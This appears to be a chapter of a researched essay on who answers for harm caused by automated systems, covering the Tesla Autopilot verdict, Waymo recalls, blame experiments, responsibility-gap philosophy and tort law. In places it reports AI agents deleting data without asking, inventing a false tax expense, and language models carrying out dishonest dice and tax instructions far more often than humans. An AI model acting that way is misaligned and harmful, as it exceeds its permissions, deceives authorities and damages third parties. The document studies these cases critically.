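On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

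McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. He told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025, jurors assigned him 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. The total loss came to about $129 million, and Tesla was liable for its share, $42.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than repay a loss.

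U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business group filed in support of Tesla, lists three features that the victims' side argued the car lacked: a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, and geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road.

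The case is relevant to dangerous routes because, although McGee chose the road, Tesla could have used geofencing to limit where its system operated. A company that knows its product works badly at intersections is better placed than its customers to prevent its use there, because drivers can't easily tell which roads are unsuitable for the software.

The Chamber replies that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that such features weren't standard at the time, and that ordinary buyers didn't expect them. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop for hazards that don't exist and be hit from behind. That is a fair objection to the braking feature, but it is less persuasive against geofencing, which would not have made the car brake.

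Judge Beth Bloom, who had presided over the trial, upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The current punitive award of $200 million is nearly five times Tesla's share, but only about one and a half times the victims' total loss.

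McGee doesn't fit the moral crumple zone well. He had a lot of control, since he was pressing the accelerator and chose to reach for his phone. He also didn't protect Tesla from blame, because the jury found it partly at fault and punished it heavily. The verdict resembles the experiment with shared control, in which people blamed the human more when the human and the car had both made a mistake. But that experiment didn't measure blame for the manufacturer, and the jurors were judging a company's design decisions.

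Vasquez had less control over the system than McGee had over his car, since she was testing equipment that her employer had set up. Yet she was the only one convicted in Tempe, while in Florida a company with the smaller share of fault has to pay $243 million. The outcomes differ partly because a civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company, while a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each of them and then prove a crime.

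### Floodwater, roadworks and police

With no driver, there is nobody in the car to become a moral crumple zone. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) summarises earlier experiments in which people blamed those responsible for automated vehicles' safety, such as the manufacturer. In one of these, making the car more autonomous increased blame most for the manufacturer and the government. People blamed the automated car itself more than an ordinary car, but less than the driver of an ordinary car. In the paper's own studies, which weren't about driving, people blamed a machine more when it was called an "autonomous robot", but they didn't blame the people in charge of safety any less.

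Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has had several incidents that are more like dangerous route choices than ordinary crashes. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water carried it into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

The Waymo car detected a flood that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This makes it harder for Waymo to argue that the danger was impossible to detect, because the system had the information a human driver would have needed but responded wrongly.

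Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all owned by Waymo, so the company had no customers to notify and nobody had to take a car to a garage. The temporary fix changed maps and added weather restrictions to keep the cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. After a car ended up in a creek, the company said it had "identified an area of improvement", according to the Miami Herald.

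A recall means a vehicle has a safety defect that the manufacturer must fix, but it doesn't determine who deserves blame or who must compensate a victim. Still, Waymo's quick change to the maps shows it had some ability to prevent such incidents, and floods are a foreseeable danger for taxi operators in Texas.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may not have recognised the construction zones, or they may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

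The second reason involves a bad trade-off. A human driver might also swerve into a closed lane to avoid another danger, and observers would ask whether that danger was worse. With a driving system, they can ask the same question of the developer, which decides long before the trip how the system should weigh one risk against another.

The problem came back in early November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On a different freeway, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed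 the problem.

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided near the construction site, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also restricted freeway trips in its other markets while it evaluated their performance. Later that month, it issued two more recalls that apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, with eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to the car journalist Stephen Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways to deal with the problem.

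The other recall concerned cars that stopped correctly but then drove on when a police officer was signalling them to stay stopped. Waymo had recalled its software for a similar fault in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

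Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, replacing them with human drivers would probably lead to more injuries. This is a strong reason to allow robotaxis, but a less convincing one to a construction worker standing behind cones that the cars have repeatedly ignored. The company can also be blamed more for the November incidents than for those in April, because by then it knew about the danger and had tried to correct it. In explaining its ban, the DMV similarly noted that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

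The passengers and other people near these cars could have done little to change the route. A passenger in the back seat can hardly be blamed for not checking first, which is the usual complaint against users. Priya could be at fault if she interfered with the robotaxi or ignored an instruction to get out, but not just for asking it to take her to the station.

### Who answers for a car with no driver?

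Traffic law traditionally punishes the driver, which is a problem when a car has none. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket, so they contacted the company.

California has since changed its rules so that police can issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when its car commits a moving violation, such as an illegal turn (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). "Manufacturer" here means the company with the permit for the automated vehicle, so the notice doesn't go to a Waymo passenger or to the carmaker that supplied the body. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, its cars' speed, the weather they may drive in, and where they may drive, as the freeway ban does.

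A notice may matter less to a large company than a ticket does to a person, who can lose their licence after a few of them. Restrictions on a whole fleet are closer to the threat of losing a licence. They also suit driverless cars because a fault in one car's software is usually present in thousands of others, and correcting it can change how the whole fleet drives.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching it, ready to step in immediately. For each authorised vehicle, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The government must set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

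Some self-driving cars will have a person on board who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. They are still responsible for things such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car signals them to take over with enough notice, they must do so, and after that they can be prosecuted like any other driver.

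Under the Act, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems during journeys without a user-in-charge. If Priya's robotaxi drove into floodwater in London, the regulator would look to the authorised company and the operator, and could fine them or suspend the car's authorisation. An injured passenger would normally claim from the vehicle's insurer, which could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025, the government said it planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

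The Act gives no such immunity to someone supervising a system like Autopilot, or to a safety driver like Vasquez. A car that needs a human to watch it isn't self-driving under the Act, so that human is still the driver. This leaves the arrangement with the greatest risk of a moral crumple zone largely unchanged. The Act does address one cause of the problem by making it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself, since people are more likely to watch the road if they know they have to.

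California's new rules also cover roads that become dangerous during a trip. Local emergency officials can electronically order manufacturers to keep their cars out of an area, for example because of a fire or flood. Companies must direct their cars in the area to leave within two minutes and may not send others in. If officials had closed Priya's road this way, a robotaxi company that sent a car there could not claim it didn't know about the water. Without such an order, the company would still have to explain why its car drove into water that its sensors could detect.

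## Can a user or a company fairly say that the AI did it?

"The AI did it" is often true as a statement about causes. Air Canada's chatbot worded the misleading answer about bereavement fares, and a coding agent deleted PocketOS's data. But people who say it usually want others to blame them less. Some laws now bar this defence in court, but users and companies can still try it on customers, colleagues and the public, who may accept it even if it isn't a good excuse.

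### Does delegating to a machine reduce punishment?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this excuse with real money. In 2019, 149 people at a German university tried to solve ten logic puzzles in five minutes. Each then chose whether to submit their own answers or a stand-in's. A computer picked one of those ten answers at random, and another participant got a bonus only if it was correct. The stand-in was another participant for 76 people and, for the other 73, an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

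The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They chose an amount for each possible case before learning which one had happened. The table shows the average amounts for a wrong answer.

| Available stand-in | The decider's own answer was wrong | The stand-in's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| An algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

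The average reward was positive in every case, so people who blamed the decider for a failure mostly did so by giving a smaller reward. Deciders who delegated to an algorithm that failed got about 4.4 units more than deciders who failed themselves. When they delegated to a person, the difference was only one unit and could be due to chance. When the answer was correct, delegating to either made no significant difference to the reward.

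So the excuse worked, but it was worth only 44 cents. The evidence is also rather thin, because the algorithm's effect only just reached statistical significance, and Feier and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether it was larger than the effect of a human stand-in. Deciders who used the algorithm also got about three units more for a correct answer. That difference could be chance too, or participants may have slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome.

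Other experiments suggest the opposite. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, cite an earlier study by Gogoll and Uhl in which people rewarded others less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) looked at people who followed selfish advice. Participants assigned 38 points of responsibility to a human adviser and 36 to an AI, so a human adviser was a slightly better excuse. In the lending experiments, people gave a bank employee a larger share of the blame when the employee's partner was an AI.

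Whether people could check the machine's work may explain part of this. Participants in Feier and colleagues' study handed over the whole task and couldn't correct the algorithm's answers. But someone who takes advice still makes the decision, and the bank employee could have questioned the AI.

Feier and colleagues worry that companies could use algorithms to escape blame for failures. But their participants, mostly in their early twenties, were judging strangers in a puzzle game, and people may be less forgiving towards a company. In YouGov's survey, people were only slightly less likely to hold a company responsible for its chatbot's mistakes than for its staff's, so using a machine doesn't seem to reduce blame much there either.

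The participants didn't make much use of the excuse either. About 56% delegated when the stand-in was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, not a significant difference. Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate.

### Blaming the AI for one's own mistakes

An excuse can also make people feel better about themselves. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in three studies with 1,259 participants. In one, 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose an "Assertive" driving style. Half imagined being the owner, and half imagined that the owner was someone called Alex. On a scale from −50 to 50, where lower scores meant more blame and more reason to feel bad, the first half rated themselves −33 and the second half rated Alex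 −36.

They also rated the car as more capable of things like sensing its surroundings when they imagined owning it (3.9 out of 7) than when Alex was the owner (3.5). Dong and Bocian take this as a sign that people see the AI as more responsible when that helps them. Dong and Bocian came to the same conclusion in a second study, where they directly varied the responsibility of an AI that advised someone on sharing money. In a third study, people were more lenient towards members of their own group than towards outsiders.

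The Tesla result is small, and perceived ability is an indirect measure of responsibility. The study also didn't test a version where the owner shared the decision with another person, so it can't show that an AI is a better excuse than a colleague.

In their last experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues asked 601 people to divide responsibility for discriminatory lending between a bank employee and a partner. Some imagined being the employee, while others judged as outsiders.

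| The employee's partner | Blame when participants imagined being the employee | Blame from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 56 | 64 |
| A human | 45 | 55 |

People were easier on themselves by eight to ten points whether their partner was a human or an AI, so having an AI partner did not make them excuse themselves more. Their share of the blame was lower with a human partner.

### Does the excuse change what people do?

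If people feel less responsible when an AI is involved, they may behave worse. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a "dictator game", in which one person decides how to split $10 with another, who has to accept. The person with the money could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for the payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of the people deciding the split chose to do it.

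In a study by Tontrup and Sprigman, people who involved ChatGPT in a transfer gave the recipient significantly less. The researchers also tested an ordinary program that followed the same procedure, to separate the effect of the AI from that of greater distance from the recipient. People who thought the AI was more responsible for the transfer were more likely to use it.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a generous disposition, who would normally have given more, were more likely to involve it. This makes it less likely that the people who involved it were just more selfish to begin with. It also makes Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation more plausible, that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and therefore have more use for an excuse.

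*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), an older experiment, found no such effect. Participants in a dictator game made the decision jointly with either another person or a machine. The type of partner didn't affect how responsible or guilty they felt, and it had only a small, insignificant effect on their choices. Perhaps a machine in 2018 seemed less capable of taking responsibility than ChatGPT does now. The games also differ, since Kirchkamp and Strobel assigned the partner, while Tontrup and Sprigman let people seek one out.

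People may want an AI to decide even when they have nothing to gain. Hüholt and Szech gave 5,639 participants a choice between two real donations, one that paid for a mosquito net for one child and one that paid for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could also delegate the choice, and they did so significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another participant. They rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to hand over the responsibility.

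That would make the excuse harder for others to judge, because the user may sincerely believe it. Someone who says "I thought it would decide better than I could" may mean it, but may have adopted that belief because it was convenient.

### Telling a machine to "maximize profit"

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that the way people instruct a machine matters a great deal. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

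| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked a set of example reports that was honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

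The first study had 597 participants, and those assigned to a machine had to delegate to it. The second had 801, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they cheated at rates similar to those in the first study. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they turned it all the way to accuracy. Most of the others could have cheated just as profitably by writing a rule that turned every roll into a six, but far fewer people were willing to do that.

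In *Tempted to cheat*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. A vague goal is tempting because the user can benefit from cheating without spelling it out and, if someone objects later, can say they never asked for a lie. Rahwan adds that even a complete log may not show what the user intended, because "maximize my profit" could be an innocent request or a veiled order to cheat.

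The excuse is suspect for the same reason. The person who benefits from the lie also chose the vague instruction, and may have chosen it to avoid knowing what the machine would do. In the dice game, anyone who understood the task and turned the dial towards profit must have known they were asking for false numbers, because no honest report could earn more than 35 cents.

Most real goals can be achieved without cheating. Someone can reduce a tax bill by claiming deductions they are entitled to, and a company can increase its profits by selling more. The experiment shows how readily people use vague goals to cheat in a game where cheating is the only way to gain, so we can't conclude from it that 85% of users who give an agent a vague goal want it to break rules.

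How much a real user is to blame depends partly on what they did before and after giving the goal. When an agent asked to reduce a user's taxes invents an expense that looks genuine, the user has a reasonable excuse if they read the return and found nothing odd. The excuse is much weaker if the refund was implausibly large and they didn't ask why. A user who discovers the false expense and keeps the money can no longer fairly blame only the AI.

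A vague request seems to reduce blame. Participants in the bank-hacking studies blamed Henry Brown much less when he asked only for money than when he ordered the crime. That seems fair in his case, because people can make money in many legal ways. The same reduction in blame would be too generous to someone who knew that the AI had no legal way to do what they asked.

### An agent that doesn't refuse

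When someone delegates a dishonest task to another person, that person may refuse. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the participants asked for some cheating, and in a dice game they didn't ask machines to cheat more than humans. In a similar game about taxes, participants intended machines to declare about 83% of the income and humans about 85%.

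Human agents, however, were much less likely than language models to follow fully dishonest instructions. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of them, although refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. But a user whose agent rarely refuses loses a check that a human helper would often provide.

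A company that offers such an agent may truthfully say that the user gave the order, but it could have trained the agent to refuse. The safeguard that worked best in the experiments was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that ban, so companies need safeguards that don't depend on the user's cooperation.

Nils Köbis mentions a follow-up led by Neele Engelmann in which people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked made no difference. Köbis thinks users are responsible if they encourage wrongdoing, even subtly, and developers are responsible if they leave out basic safeguards. He also blames interfaces that make it easy to give morally dubious instructions. So blaming the user may not fully excuse a company, just as blaming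 the AI does not fully excuse a user.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

So far, the excuse that the AI did it looks bad mainly because people could have known better. It is harder to dismiss if they couldn't have. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that no person can fairly take responsibility for a growing class of machine actions. Oimann and Tollon quote his reason in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*: "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions".

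1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
2. Some machines act so independently that neither their makers nor their users have enough control or knowledge.
3. It would therefore be unjust to hold those people responsible for what such a machine does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
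5. So nobody is responsible, although people feel that somebody should be.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't justify blaming the AI, because step 4 rules that out. A company that accepted the argument would have to say that nobody is to blame.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. Somebody decided what the agent could do without asking, even if nobody may have controlled the particular sentence it wrote or the command it picked. In the PocketOS case, Railway could have required confirmation before a deletion. There is a responsibility gap only if these earlier decisions were reasonable too, and they were not in most of the incidents where a company had received a warning or a user had turned off a check.

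Oimann and Tollon point out that the dispute partly depends on what responsibility is. On one view, someone is responsible if they had abilities such as control and knowledge, whether or not others blame them. Another view, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, grounds responsibility in how people hold each other responsible, through reactions such as resentment. They found that philosophers who believe there is a responsibility gap hold the first view.

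The choice affects how much the experiments matter. If responsibility depends on control and knowledge, a survey can show whom people blame but not who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon give the example of young children, who wouldn't become responsible just because most people started blaming them. Even Strawson's followers generally add that a reaction has to be fitting, so they wouldn't let majority opinion decide who is responsible either.

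### Do people accept that a robot can't be blamed?

Many philosophers find step 4 obvious, but the public is less sure. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with AI, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either many people became ill because the season was dry, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was hurt. Participants rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

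Whether Jarvis knew about the risk made by far the most difference. People blamed Jarvis much more for running the risk knowingly, whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They judged the act about equally wrong in all three cases, but blamed the robot somewhat less. They also said that the robot knew about the pollution, even when the researchers offered more cautious wording, such as "had information".

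Oddly, when Jarvis knew about the pollution, people blamed the robot *less* if the pollution made others ill than if it hurt nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people become more careful about blaming a robot once there are victims, because they want to find a human who will answer for the harm. If so, the excuse "the AI did it" would work worst when the harm is serious.

The study doesn't show whether participants were looking for someone else to blame, because they rated only Jarvis. The difference was also barely significant, and it could have been chance when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution. The finding about knowledge is much stronger and probably more useful for judging a user or a company.

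### Wanting to punish someone

The philosopher John Danaher described a related problem in 2016, which he called the retribution gap. As Feier and colleagues summarise it, people are naturally inclined to look for a culprit to punish when someone is harmed, but if a robot caused the harm, there may be no suitable culprit. Danaher worried that people would then punish a scapegoat, which could threaten the rule of law.

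Matthias's gap concerns whom people can fairly hold responsible, while Danaher's arises when people want to punish someone but have no proper target. Danaher's gap could exist even if Matthias is wrong, for example if the people responsible owe the victim an explanation but don't deserve punishment.

Feier and colleagues mention a possible example of scapegoating. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, people attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. They may have wanted to punish someone for it, or they may have been protesting against tests on their streets. Another possible scapegoat is a human who becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

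The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld replies that wanting to punish someone doesn't justify doing it, so people should control the urge if nobody deserves punishment. He is right about fairness, but in practice victims may not be able to control it. They would probably find it easier if someone explained what had happened and offered to put it right.

Danaher himself later defended some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) is about choices that leave something to regret whatever a person does. Leaving such a choice to a machine can spare people part of the burden of making it, but only if others accept that nobody will be responsible in the usual way. Hüholt and Szech's donation choice is a mild example, since both charities do a lot of good and someone misses out either way.

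The argument doesn't excuse a person who turns a dial to "maximize profit", because they could have been honest and lost 25 cents at most. Companies might also be tempted to use it to describe ordinary cost-cutting as a tragic choice. A hospital that uses an AI to choose between two equally urgent patients has a much better claim to Danaher's defence than one that uses an AI because it hired too few nurses.

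### Risks that people knowingly take

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus denies that AI removes the user's responsibility. As Stuart and Kneer report his view, users who knowingly take a risk with an AI are responsible for the resulting harm, even if they didn't predict the exact event. Someone who leaves a bonfire burning on a windy day is responsible if it burns down the neighbour's shed, even if they expected the sparks to blow the other way.

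This reply applies to many of the incidents. Tassos knew that Turbo mode let the agent run commands without asking, and Anthropic knew it was testing an agent on live websites. The reply also fits Stuart and Kneer's finding that knowledge of the risk mattered a lot.

Knowing about a risk doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy, because nearly everything useful carries some risk. A careful driver knows that cars kill people but isn't to blame for an unavoidable accident. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable and whether the person took suitable precautions. Whether someone knew the risk also depends on how it is described. Every user knows that "AI makes mistakes", and if that were enough, users would be responsible for anything an agent did.

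### Too many responsible people?

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is usually too much responsibility rather than too little. He considers someone responsible for a harm if others can reasonably ask them to answer for it. He thinks a person must answer if they helped to cause the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. He doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the child's parents are entitled to ask what happened, and that the driver should explain, assure them that he took care, and perhaps apologise. Porter and colleagues take a narrower view and would ask people to answer only for harms they could reasonably have foreseen.

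Kiener defends his view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Someone who promised to take their children to the beach today, and couldn't, still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow. Similarly, the driver's duty to avoid hitting people doesn't disappear once he has hit someone, and answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

Many people can meet Kiener's two conditions when an AI causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-saving tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, rejecting the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share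 it. Carro and Lagnado's participants seemed to agree, since they gave several parties high blame ratings at once.

In practice, a victim can't question every engineer, tester, manager and user, but picking one of them seems arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitable could step forward and take responsibility, so that others could fairly hold them to account. A company could do this by naming someone in advance to deal with victims.

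Critics may object that answering for a harm isn't real responsibility, or that a gap in *blame* remains. Kiener replies that they would have to explain why blame is still needed once everyone involved answers properly. That is a good reply if nobody did anything wrong, because then the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame. If someone did do something wrong, he agrees that blame may be appropriate, and asking people to answer for the harm is a good way to find out whether anyone did.

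But an explanation doesn't replace what the victim has lost. Kiener separates answering from legal liability, but Gardner's idea also supports repair. A guest who trips over a rug and breaks a vase will usually offer to replace it, and the host can accept without thinking the guest did wrong. Someone who uses or sells an AI agent benefits from it, while a stranger it harms may not. It seems unfair to leave the stranger with the loss just because nobody was careless.

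The case for paying is stronger for companies than for private users, because a company can spread the cost of rare accidents over all its customers, while a single accident could ruin one user. If users had to repair every harm, companies could also leave them to pay for dangers that only the companies could reduce.

### One cancelled scan

Suppose Ruth asks her AI agent to move a hospital appointment to Thursday. She reads the change it proposes, sees nothing wrong and approves it. The company that built and sells the agent tested it on thousands of bookings, including some at this hospital. By an unusual coincidence, the agent's request arrives at the same moment as another one, and the hospital's system deletes a scan appointment belonging to a different patient, Adam Haddad. He takes an unpaid day off work for the scan, finds it is no longer booked and has to wait another month. Nobody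 had reason to expect this. The example is invented because in real incidents people usually dispute what somebody could have foreseen.

Matthias's argument is right about blame. Neither Ruth nor the company could have known, and both took care, so either can fairly say "the AI did it" if they mean that they did nothing wrong.

Haddad may still be furious and may take it out on the receptionist, who wasn't involved. This is Danaher's retribution gap on a small scale. Danaher's later defence of some gaps doesn't apply here, because nobody faced a tragic choice.

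Leveringhaus's reply applies more to the company than to Ruth. She accepted the risk that the agent would pick a bad time for her, but not the risk that it would make a stranger lose his scan. The company knew that software that changes records in other organisations' systems would sometimes go wrong in ways its tests had missed. The company is therefore responsible for taking that risk, but it deserves no blame if the risk was small and its testing was good.

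On Kiener's view, the company has to answer to Haddad. "The AI did it" is a poor answer because Haddad will want to know how it happened and whether it could happen again, and the company has the logs. Ruth can at most be expected to say what she asked for and approved. Kiener assumes that users share a duty to guard against an activity's usual risks, but losing a stranger's scan is hardly a usual risk of moving an appointment.

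If **repair without fault** is fair, the company should cover Haddad's lost pay. The hospital can give him the next free slot, which he probably cares about more than the money.

Now suppose that before Ruth approved the change, the agent warned her that recent changes at this hospital had deleted other patients' bookings, and advised her to phone instead. She was in a hurry and clicked "continue". She knew about the danger and could easily have avoided it, so she deserves blame, and Matthias's argument no longer protects her. But the warning also proves that the company knew about the danger. It could have blocked such changes until someone fixed the problem, so it can't put all the blame on Ruth. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would have changed much less, because it applies to every task and gives her no reason to phone the hospital about this one.

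In another version, Ruth got no warning. To release the agent before a competitor's, the company skipped its usual test of what happens when two requests arrive at once. Ruth's excuse is as good as in the original case. The company can't say that nobody could have foreseen the problem, since it chose not to check for it. People would probably agree, because Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that hadn't tested its system properly more than the AI or the user.

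The company might reply that the test would have missed the fault anyway. If so, the company was still careless, but its carelessness didn't cause Haddad to lose his scan, and the case for making it pay is once more based on repair. But the company would need good evidence for this claim, such as the result of running the test now on the old version of the agent. If nobody can tell what the test would have found, the company shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt, because it created that doubt by skipping the test.

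## Who pays in court when people blame the AI itself?

Adam Haddad couldn't sue the AI agent over his cancelled scan. A court can order only a legal person to pay, meaning a human being or an organisation, and an AI is neither. Someone who thinks an agent was at fault has to find a person or company whose connection to the agent makes them liable.

In one story that Nguyen and colleagues wrote for mock jurors, the owner of an online electronics shop shares a server with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The shop owner manages the server, doesn't label anyone's files and ignores two emails recommending free backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The agent finds the server full, assumes that orders older than a week no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of them belonged to the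 shop, which loses $100,000.

The shop owner can sue the restaurant owner, the company behind the agent, or both. His main legal routes are negligence, vicarious liability and product liability.

### Negligence

The shop owner can sue for negligence anyone who owed him a duty of care and whose carelessness caused his loss. Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors to recognise legal fault by asking whether a careful party would have acted differently, whether doing so would probably have prevented the harm, and whether people could reasonably foresee such harm from such an act. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands, and whose patient dies of an infection, is at fault on all three tests.

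The company could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files. The case against the restaurant owner is weaker because he had no technical skills and had promised nothing about the server, though he could have mentioned the other data. Both can reply that the shop owner should have made backups.

Agents make foreseeability harder to judge. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a developer can't predict which mistake a model will make, and a user can't predict which steps it will take to carry out a vague request. Other scholars answer that courts can ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Nobody expected this agent to decide that old orders were worthless, but anyone who builds such agents knows that they sometimes delete the wrong files. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but doubts that it helps divide the fault. That seems right, because both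 the company and the restaurant owner could have foreseen a loss described so generally.

Careful people can also cause harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders. In the original version of Haddad's case, both Ruth and the company took care, so Haddad would lose a negligence claim and bear the cost himself.

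### Vicarious liability

An employer has to pay for an employee's wrong even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. The victim must prove that the employee did something wrong in the course of the job, and the employer then takes on the employee's whole share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, above which a victim can collect the full damages from one defendant.

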